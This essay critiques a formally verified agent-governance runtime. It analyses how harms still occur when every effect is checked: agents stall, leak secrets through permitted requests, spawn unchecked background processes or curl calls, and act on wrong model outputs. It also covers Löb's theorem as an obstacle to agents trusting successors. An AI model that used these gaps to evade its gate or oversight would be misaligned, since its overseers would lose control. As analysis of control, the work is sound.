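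McCann's paper is inconsistent about whether the developers of s2n tested its specifications against C code or verified them. He correctly describes the Haskell version of seL4 as an intermediate step "toward full verification", but the published claim about seL4 rests on the proof that followed. McCann's tests correspond at most to the intermediate step.

McCann says in his defence that no production system as complex as his has a complete proof of its runtime. Verifying the whole Erlang virtual machine would be a huge task, and both seL4 and s2n have unverified parts. But the safety theorem depends mainly on a much smaller piece of code, which requests permission and then performs the effect. A refinement proof for that code alone would bring Mashin closer to s2n, whose developers also verified only selected parts.

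Mashin's current evidence is most like Cedar's. It is stronger in one respect, because the permission functions Mashin runs come from its Rocq model, while Cedar's developers wrote theirs separately. But McCann also claims that no effect happens without a permission decision, while Cedar only has to return the right decision.

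## Which harms can occur when every effect has been checked?

If the stricter theorem about Gov holds and Mashin's runtime matches the model exactly, an agent can affect the outside world only after four yes answers. It may still stop working when someone needs it, leak a secret through requests that the policy permits, start a program that nobody checks, or carry out a harmful order that the policy allows. A hypothetical agent that works for a medical clinic can do all of these.

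### An agent that stops working

The clinic's agent repeats the same round forever. It queries the database for new blood results, reports usage statistics to an outside company by web request, and alerts a doctor if a result is dangerous. One night, someone withdraws its permission to send the statistics. In the model, the refused request becomes *spin*, so the agent never reads another blood result and no doctor gets an alert. From then on, it can't violate any safety property of events, because it produces no more events.

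McCann acknowledges that denial "trades liveness for safety". The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is that a mistaken refusal will stop it. If the checks wrongly refuse one request in 1,000, independently each time, an agent has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 1,000 requests. An agent meant to run forever will eventually stop with probability 1. McCann uses the same calculation to argue against monitors that miss 1% of actions, but it applies equally to mistaken refusals at his own gate.

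An agent that receives an error after a refusal could carry on and alert the doctor, or it could give up. The safety theorem would hold in either case.

Coinduction is the wrong tool for proving that an agent eventually acts. Consider these rules:

```
Vis Act k    will act
Tau t        will act if t will act
Vis Ask k    will act if k yes and k no will both act
```

If we read them coinductively, we can prove that *spin* will act, by assuming it, taking one silent step and arriving back at the assumption. We need the least fixed point, in which every branch of a derivation ends at an Act. But then *loop* fails too, because every answer may be no. The proof needs an assumption about the environment, for instance that it will refuse at most m more times:

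```
(m, Vis Act k)   will act
(m, Tau t)       will act if (m, t) will act
(m, Vis Ask k)   will act if (m, k yes) will act
                 and, when m > 0, (m − 1, k no) will act
```

We now show by induction on m that (m, loop) will act. If the answer is yes, it leads directly to an Act. The answer can be no only when m > 0, and it then leads back to (m − 1, loop), which will act by the induction hypothesis.

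The safety theorem holds whatever results the checks return, so it can't justify an assumption like this one. McCann's closest result is that a program that reaches a goal without governance can also reach it with governance if every check passes. The clinic would have to establish separately that the checks always return a result and that alerts pass them. It could instead require an alert within ten minutes, which is a safety property, but the trees in the model contain no clock.

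### Two permitted requests that leak a secret

Now suppose the agent looks up whether a patient has a certain illness, which the database records as 0 or 1. It then requests page 0 or page 1 from an outside server, and repeats this for one patient after another, forever. The server's owner sees only which pages the agent requests. One version of the agent, *leaky*, requests the page whose number it found in the database. Another version, *mixed*, picks a page at random.

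| Database answer | Page requested | Possible for *leaky* | Possible for *mixed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The clinic's policy permits queries and page requests, so both versions pass every check, although *leaky* reveals every diagnosis and *mixed* reveals none. Every run of *leaky* is also a possible run of *mixed*, because the random choices in *mixed* may happen to match the diagnoses. So any condition on single runs that all runs of *mixed* meet is also met by all runs of *leaky*. A gate that checks one run at a time therefore can't stop *leaky* without also blocking something that *mixed* might do. It can ban web requests after a query, but this stops both agents.

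Whether a run reveals a secret depends on which other runs are possible. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a condition on the whole set of a system's runs a hyperproperty. Secrecy is their main example. Another example is a limit on the average response time over all runs, since one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough.

A secrecy policy may also have to account for probabilities. If *mixed* picked the matching page nine times out of ten, all four rows of the table would still be possible, but the server's owner would learn a lot about each patient.

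*Leaky* therefore refines *mixed*, so this is another case where refinement breaks secrecy. Even if McCann had an ordinary refinement proof for Mashin's runtime, it would not be enough to show that a secrecy result for the model also holds for the server. Mantel (2001) proposes refinement operators that preserve information-flow properties, and Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* developed pop-refinement as another remedy.

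Some secrecy policies survive refinement. One requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. Two short logs, one for a healthy patient and one for an ill patient, are enough to show that *leaky* violates it. Removing runs from a system can't create such a pair, so a refinement can't introduce a violation. However, the policy is so strict that it also rejects *mixed*, because an outsider can see its random choices.

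Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k runs are always enough to show a violation of a policy, the policy is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. For the clinic, we could run two copies of an agent with different diagnoses and prove by coinduction that they always request the same pages, which is true, for example, of an agent that always requests page 0.

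A language model makes this proof harder. If the agent puts the diagnosis into a prompt, the two copies send different prompts, and a proof that assumes nothing about the model must allow for different answers. A later web request that depends on the answer may then reveal the diagnosis.

We can accept *mixed* and still reject *leaky* by requiring that for every run there is a second run in which the database returns only zeros and the server receives the same page requests. *Mixed* meets this condition because the second run can pick whatever page the first one picked. *Leaky* fails as soon as the first run requests page 1.

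Correnson and Finkbeiner's coinductive method covers conditions of this form, as long as the required relation between the runs is itself a safety property. Such a proof can fail even when the claim is true, because it must construct the second run step by step without using the first run's later events. Suppose the first agent requests a blank page and then chooses between page 0 and page 1, while the second must choose before requesting the blank page. Every run of the first agent has a matching run of the second, but the proof must fix the second agent's choice before the first agent has made its own. Correnson and Finkbeiner suggest "prophecy variables", which would let the proof use the first run's later choices when constructing the second run. They leave the application to interaction trees for future work.

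Their definition of a trace also causes a problem for Mashin, because it includes only runs with infinitely many events. An agent that leaks one diagnosis and then enters *spin* after a refusal has no such run, so any claim about all its traces is vacuously true. Applying the method to Gov therefore requires either also counting runs that stop producing events, or changing Gov so that the agent continues with visible events after a refusal.

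An agent can reveal a secret by failing to send a request. For example, an agent might request a forbidden command if a patient is ill and page 0 otherwise. In McCann's model, the refusal of the forbidden command silences the agent, so the server's owner can infer the illness when no request for page 0 arrives.

### Commands and outside services

Suppose the clinic's agent may run commands but may not make web requests. It asks to run *curl*, a standard program for sending web requests, and the gate approves the request because the agent has the capability for commands. In effect, permission to run commands is permission to do anything commands can do on that server. After McCann's bug fix, even agents at the second-lowest trust level can have this permission.

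A command can also leave a program running in the background. Gov issues its three records once the command returns, and the background program keeps running even if Gov refuses the agent's next request. McCann assumes "no hidden effects", meaning that all effects pass through the event types in his model. If the background program's later actions count as separate effects, the assumption is false on any server that permits such commands. If they count as part of the approved command, the assumption holds, but one approval may cover a week of unsupervised activity.

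The clinic could run each command in a sandbox that has no network access and stops all remaining processes when the command ends. It would then have to trust the sandbox as well as the gate.

An outside service is harder to contain. Suppose the clinic's agent asks a courier company's AI agent to get a blood sample to a laboratory by noon. The company's agent might hire a driver and tell him the patient's name. The clinic's gate handles only the request and the reply, and the clinic can't put the company's computers in a sandbox. But it can withhold the patient's name and give its own agent an account with a low spending limit. A call to another Mashin program is different, because Gov also checks that program's requests.

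### Answers from a language model

The safety theorem holds for every text a language model might return, so the clinic can switch models without a new proof. Even if an attacker takes control of the model through instructions hidden in a document, no effect bypasses the checks. But the theorem applies equally to a model that is wrong once in a billion answers and to one that is always wrong. McCann does not formalise probabilities, and he excludes from the scope of his work whether answers are harmful or true.

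Suppose the agent queries the model for a drug dose and orders that dose from the pharmacy. The patient needs 5 mg, but the model outputs 50 mg. The policy lets the agent order drugs, so all four checks pass. The log differs from the log of a correct order only in the dose.

Better models make such mistakes rarer, but no model can answer every question correctly. McCann's "Necessity Theorem", which he proves on paper, includes the similar claim that no computable function can answer every factual question correctly. He concludes that AI systems need a component they can't fully analyse, such as a language model.

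The claim about computable functions is true, because a function that answered every factual question could be used to determine whether any given program halts. But McCann's proof is faulty. He applies Rice's theorem to the property of answering every factual question correctly. The theorem requires that some programs have the property, but he is trying to show that none does. His conclusion doesn't follow either, because language models are computable functions, as he says himself, and the same limit applies to them.

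The clinic could make the gate refuse orders above a certain dose. McCann's policy language, as printed, can't express this rule because it has no access to the contents of a request. Extending the language would be easy, but choosing the right limit is harder because it depends on what the drug does in a patient's body.

### Adding a model of the world

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which aims to prove claims about the consequences of an AI system's actions. The framework uses a world model, a mathematical description of how those actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of harm. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

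Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose that the peak concentration of a drug in the blood is the dose divided by a volume V, which varies between patients. The drug is toxic above 0.4 mg per litre, and at most one adult in a million has a V below 20 litres. After a dose of 8 mg, the concentration is toxic exactly when 8/V > 0.4, which means V < 20. So

P(toxic concentration) = P(V < 20) ≤ 0.000001

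An 8 mg dose carries a risk of at most one in a million, and a smaller dose carries no more. So if the gate refuses every order above 8 mg, the risk from a single dose is at most one in a million, whatever the language model answers.

McCann briefly considers two ways a system could use a world model. It could judge the consequences of actions, in which case he thinks Rice's theorem applies, or it could restrict which actions are available. The dose limit combines the two. Someone works out the consequences once, in a proof, and the gate then only has to compare two numbers. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a verifier, like a type checker, may reject harmless actions that nobody has proved safe.

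A more serious objection is that the world model may be wrong. If a child has a V of 10 litres, 8 mg produces a concentration of 0.8 mg per litre, twice the toxic level. An adult may already have taken a dose at home. The proof is still valid in both cases, but its assumptions are false.

A world model can leave uncertain quantities open, so that the proof covers a range of values. But to cover patients with a V of 10 litres, the clinic would have to lower the limit to 4 mg, which is too little for an adult who needs 5 mg. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with measurements and switch to a simple fallback when they disagree. The fallback needs its own safety argument, since a patient who depends on a drug may come to harm if the agent stops ordering it.

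Some harms are also hard to specify. A toxic concentration is easy to write down, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether an agent's advice misleads a patient. One sensible approach is to begin with narrow tasks for which engineers or doctors already have well-tested models, but this leaves out general-purpose agents, whose tasks nobody can list in advance.

For such agents, guaranteed safe AI was still a research agenda in 2026. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann cites the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI to support his view that safety must come from a system's architecture. In *Effect-Transparent Governance*, he contrasts his machine-checked proofs with frameworks that only propose properties to verify. But his proofs include no model of what an effect does to the world and no limit on the probability of harm. The two approaches could work together, because a proved dose limit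 protects patients only if every order passes through a gate that enforces it.

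## Can an agent prove that an endless line of successors will be safe?

A gate protects patients only while it stays in place, and an AI agent that writes software might one day write its own replacement, which could write another, and so on without end. Coinduction seems like the right tool here, because the whole line is safe if every agent in it does no harm and builds only agents that follow the same rule. This argument works when a program can check the rule mechanically, but it fails when each agent has to accept its successor on the grounds that the successor's proofs are reliable.

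### A proof from outside the line

Let F(X) be the set of agents that do no harm themselves and build only agents in X. By the coinduction principle, an agent and all its descendants are safe if the agent belongs to a set R with R ⊆ F(R).

Suppose only one small module of the clinic's agent can order drugs or start new agents. The module refuses doses above 8 mg, and it starts a new agent only if an exact copy of the module has the same exclusive control in that agent. Let R be the set of all agents controlled by this module in this way. They never order more than 8 mg, and they start only members of R. So R ⊆ F(R), and every agent in the line stays within the limit, even if each uses a different language model from its parent.

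McCann's Governance Invariance Theorem, his result about programs that supervise other programs, is also a proof from outside. With A for the type of a program's result, he defines the programs at level n as follows:

```
machine_at_level n A := itree DirectiveE A
```

The level n appears on the left but not on the right, so it doesn't change the type. McCann proves the theorem by induction on n, but the step from n to n + 1 doesn't use the induction hypothesis, because both cases just apply the main safety theorem. The same reasoning gives his corollary that the union of all levels is governed.

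Because n changes nothing, the theorem establishes nothing about monitoring. A program that returns immediately counts as a level-1 program, even though it monitors nothing. The theorem also uses the same operator Gov at every level, so it doesn't cover a successor that an agent installs on a rented server with a different runtime.

Even an ordinary call to another program requires the assumption that the runtime starts the called program separately under Gov. The theorem doesn't show that it does. In the model, a base handler turns the directive CallMachine into I/O events only. If the handler ran the called program itself, that program's effects would not be checked individually.

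### Successors that reason

The clinic's module only has to compare two pieces of code. That is not enough if a successor may have entirely new code and has to decide for itself what is safe. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that existing verification methods could ensure that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that verifying an AI general that runs a whole war would be a different problem.

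A parent can't predict everything a more intelligent successor will do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict such agents. So the parent has to reason about its successor in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* describes the goal of making this reasoning reliable even when later versions are far more intelligent than the first.

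Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that takes a fallback action, such as doing nothing, unless it is given a proof that another action has at least as much expected utility. An untrusted component, the suggester, may propose an action together with such a proof, written in a fixed formal theory T, for example ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action only if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can conclude that the agent never takes an action with lower expected utility than the fallback, however the suggester works.

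Now suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a successor of the same design. Call an action safe if it is no worse than the fallback. By inspecting the successor's code, the agent can prove in T that

> the successor takes an action a only if a is the fallback or T proves "a is safe".

But it needs to prove that the successor takes an action only if the action *is* safe. To get there, T must also prove, for every action a, that

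> if T proves "a is safe", then a is safe.

The designers believed this when they built the first agent. The question is whether T can prove it.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Write □P for "T proves P". In 1955, Martin Löb published a theorem about any theory T that a computer can list the axioms of and that contains enough arithmetic to reason about proofs:

> If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

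In the words of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P". A standard construction gives such an L for any P. Suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T also proves each of these lines:

```
1.  L → (□L → P)        definition of L
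2.  □L → (□□L → □P)     T proves line 1, and can verify that it does
3.  □L → □□L            T can verify any proof in T
4.  □L → □P             from 2 and 3
5.  □L → P              from 4 and the assumption □P → P
6.  L                   from 5 and the definition of L
7.  □L                  T has just proved L
8.  P                   from 5 and 7
```

Let P be "a is safe". If T proves □P → P for every action a, then T proves that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. In this model, the fallback is then the worst possible policy. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T doesn't prove 0 = 1, so T is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

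Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the consequence for AI in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't use this argument to approve a successor that also reasons in ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code unchanged as a choice of successor, so the agent can't use the argument to approve keeping its own code either.

They find the same obstacle in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it has proved that the rewrite is better than staying as it is. The machine also can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine might accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one. So it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than doing nothing.

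Having limited memory and time doesn't automatically free real agents from the obstacle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources.

The obstacle appears at the first hand-over, so it doesn't arise because the line is endless. The obstacle doesn't affect the clinic's module, because T can prove R ⊆ F(R) without assuming that its own theorems are true.

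### Why "later" works and "provable" does not

Guarded recursion, a way of defining endless objects step by step, has a rule that looks just like Löb's theorem but serves as a coinduction principle. Write ▷P, pronounced "later P", for "P holds one step from now". The rule is

(▷P → P) → P

The rule follows from ordinary induction if each statement is true or false at each number n, as "safe for n steps" is. The statement ▷P is always true at 0, and it is true at n + 1 exactly when P is true at n. Suppose ▷P → P is true at every n. Since ▷P is true at 0, so is P. Then ▷P is true at 1, so P is too, and so on for every n.

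For the small agent *loop*, let P be "*loop* is safe". One round of *loop* contains nothing forbidden and leads back to *loop*, so if the agent is safe from the next step on, it is safe now. This is ▷P → P, and the rule gives P. For *faulty*, which acts twice on one permission, let P be "*faulty* is safe". Then ▷P → P is false at the smallest n that includes the second act, because P is false there but ▷P, which covers one step fewer, is true.

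Löb's theorem and the rule for ▷ are both correct, but their premises are very different. We can establish ▷P → P by examining one step of the program, because ▷P leaves that step to check. If P is "the whole line of agents is safe", then □P is about the same line and the same number of steps, so it leaves no step to check. A successor may find its proof a year after its parent did, but T has the same theorems in both years, so the delay doesn't provide one. To establish □P → P, we would have to know that T would not prove P if P were false, and examining a step of the program doesn't show that.

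### Putting it off forever

Requiring a real step makes circular reasoning valid for safety properties, but not for liveness properties. Fallenstein and Soares show this with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each moment the agent can press it, or wait and face the same choice again. The agent reasons, "If I wait, then at the next moment I'll either press the button or have a proof that it will get pressed anyway. Either way, it gets pressed, so I can wait." The agent waits, and since every later moment is the same, it never presses the button.

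The agent's reasoning contains the same mistake as the coinductive proof that *spin* will act. Its goal must be defined as a least fixed point so that endless waiting doesn't count as success.

Guarded recursion does not help either. Define P as "the agent presses now, or ▷P". Then ▷P → P is trivially true, and the rule gives P even if the agent never presses. There is no contradiction, because P at n means only that the first n steps don't rule out a press. A safety property holds if no finite number of steps can refute it, but no finite number of steps can refute "the button will be pressed" even when it is false.

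Giving each agent a different theory doesn't remove the paradox. Suppose agent 0 uses theory T₀, agent 1 uses T₁ and so on, and each theory can describe the whole series. Suppose also that each Tᵢ proves that Tᵢ₊₁ is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Agent i waits if Tᵢ proves that a later agent will press, and otherwise presses. Now Tᵢ can prove that a later agent will press:

- If agent i + 1 presses, the claim is true.
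- If agent i + 1 waits, then Tᵢ₊₁ has proved that some agent after it will press. Since Tᵢ₊₁ is sound, one of them will.

So agent i waits. The same holds for every i, so nobody presses, and every theory in the series has proved something false.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a general theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an endless series extends ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then every theory in the series has only nonstandard models. Such a model contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra numbers larger than all of these. So the theories may be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the button. In the model, somebody presses it at a time step numbered by one of the extra numbers, which no real clock reaches.

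An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox only because of the Löbian obstacle. It can't prove that waiting is fine, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button. Any method that lets agents trust their successors must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

Replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough to avoid the paradox. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano and others, designed to avoid the obstacle, suffers from almost the same paradox. The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that it also arises with a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. At every step, the device can consistently assign probability 1 to the claim that the button will be pressed then or later, even though no agent ever presses it, because each answer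 depends only on the next one.

A countdown solves the button problem, just as a limit on refusals did for *loop*. Each agent that waits must give its successor a smaller number than the one it received, and an agent that receives 0 must press the button. The drawback is that the first agent has to limit the number of delays in advance.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a line of agents in which each successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the assumption that what Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. The seventh successor uses T₀ and can't justify another by this argument.

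Fallenstein and Soares think a 2013 result by Fallenstein is more promising. It gives a series of sound theories in which each Tₙ trusts the next one up, Tₙ₊₁, so the series never runs out. This trust covers only statements of the form "for every time t, ψ(t)", where a computer can check ψ(t) for any given t. Their example of ψ(t) is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world".

For statements of this form, Tₙ needs to prove only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is weaker than proving it sound. If such a statement is false, it fails at some particular time t, and Tₙ₊₁ can prove the failure by calculation. If Tₙ₊₁ also proved the statement, it would be inconsistent. So a consistent Tₙ₊₁ proves no false statement of this form. The argument depends on the failure at t, which is the finite witness that every violated safety property has. The method doesn't extend to "someone will press the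 button", because no finite stretch of time without a press shows that statement to be false.

The method can handle goals that lose value over time. Suppose a press at time t is worth 1/2ᵗ. The claim that the line achieves at least 1/8 is a safety property, since it fails as soon as time 3 passes without a press. Fallenstein and Soares use the same idea to compare a proposed action with the fallback. If the action is worse, after finitely many steps even the best possible future can't make up the difference. Agents that use this method must give up goals for which timing doesn't matter, and they can't keep the same theory from one version to the next.

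A reader's comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests having the parent check only that its successor never acts without a proof in T that the action is safe, and builds only successors with the same restriction. The parent can verify this without trusting T, much as the clinic's module compares code. People who believe that T is sound can then conclude that the line is safe. But the agents can't draw that conclusion themselves, so someone has to build the rule into them, and the line can never improve its basic logic.

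*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin 2026) presents a working system that keeps the judge separate in this way. Programs in it can change the interpreter that runs them, but each change must come with a Lean proof, which a small checker inspects. A language model may propose both, since neither has to be trusted. The proof must show that the change extends the language without altering what already worked. For example, the checker accepts a change that makes "(2 3 4)" mean 2 × 3 × 4 while "(+ 1 2)" remains 3. It rejects a change that doubles every numerical result.

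The acceptance rules can change too, but only with the approval of a checker one level up. Each level here has its own rules, unlike the levels in McCann's theorem. Löb's theorem would matter if someone proposed a new checker that accepts everything Lean proves, and the old checker required a Lean proof that whatever the new one accepts is right. Amin lists the theory of such repeated reflection as an open question.

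Other researchers change the logic. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the parent's difficulty is that it must affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make. The paper adds to arithmetic a notion of assertibility, which is weaker than truth. An agent can affirm its own soundness in this weaker sense, but must then be willing to act on claims that are only assertible. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem isn't derivable in their logic, which lacks the principle behind line 3 of the proof above. Such a logic may suit human-like reasoners, but an agent that checks formal proofs can also check that it has checked them, so line 3 holds for its theory.

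More recent work studies trust without requiring proofs. In the project description *Seeking Collaborators*, a set of properties "tiles" if agents that have them never choose a self-modification that removes them. Abram Demski and two co-authors proved a tiling theorem in 2025, but only for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes one of its assumptions. If an agent misjudges by ε how well its future self will choose, the guarantee weakens by the same ε. This remains a permanent obstacle unless the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, for all possible self-modifications at once. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, he now models human science and AI as two systems that gradually improve their probabilities for mathematical claims, and asks when one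 should trust the other.

Today's self-improving coding agents don't attempt such proofs. Wang, Piękos and colleagues write in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that these agents usually favour modifications that score well on programming benchmarks, although a high score is a poor guide to whether an agent's descendants will improve. Their method instead estimates an agent's potential to produce better descendants.

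Any estimate leaves some chance of a bad successor. As with mistaken refusals, if the risk is the same at every hand-over, an endless line will eventually produce one. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the total risk is at most 2%, but someone would have to show that the risk falls that fast.
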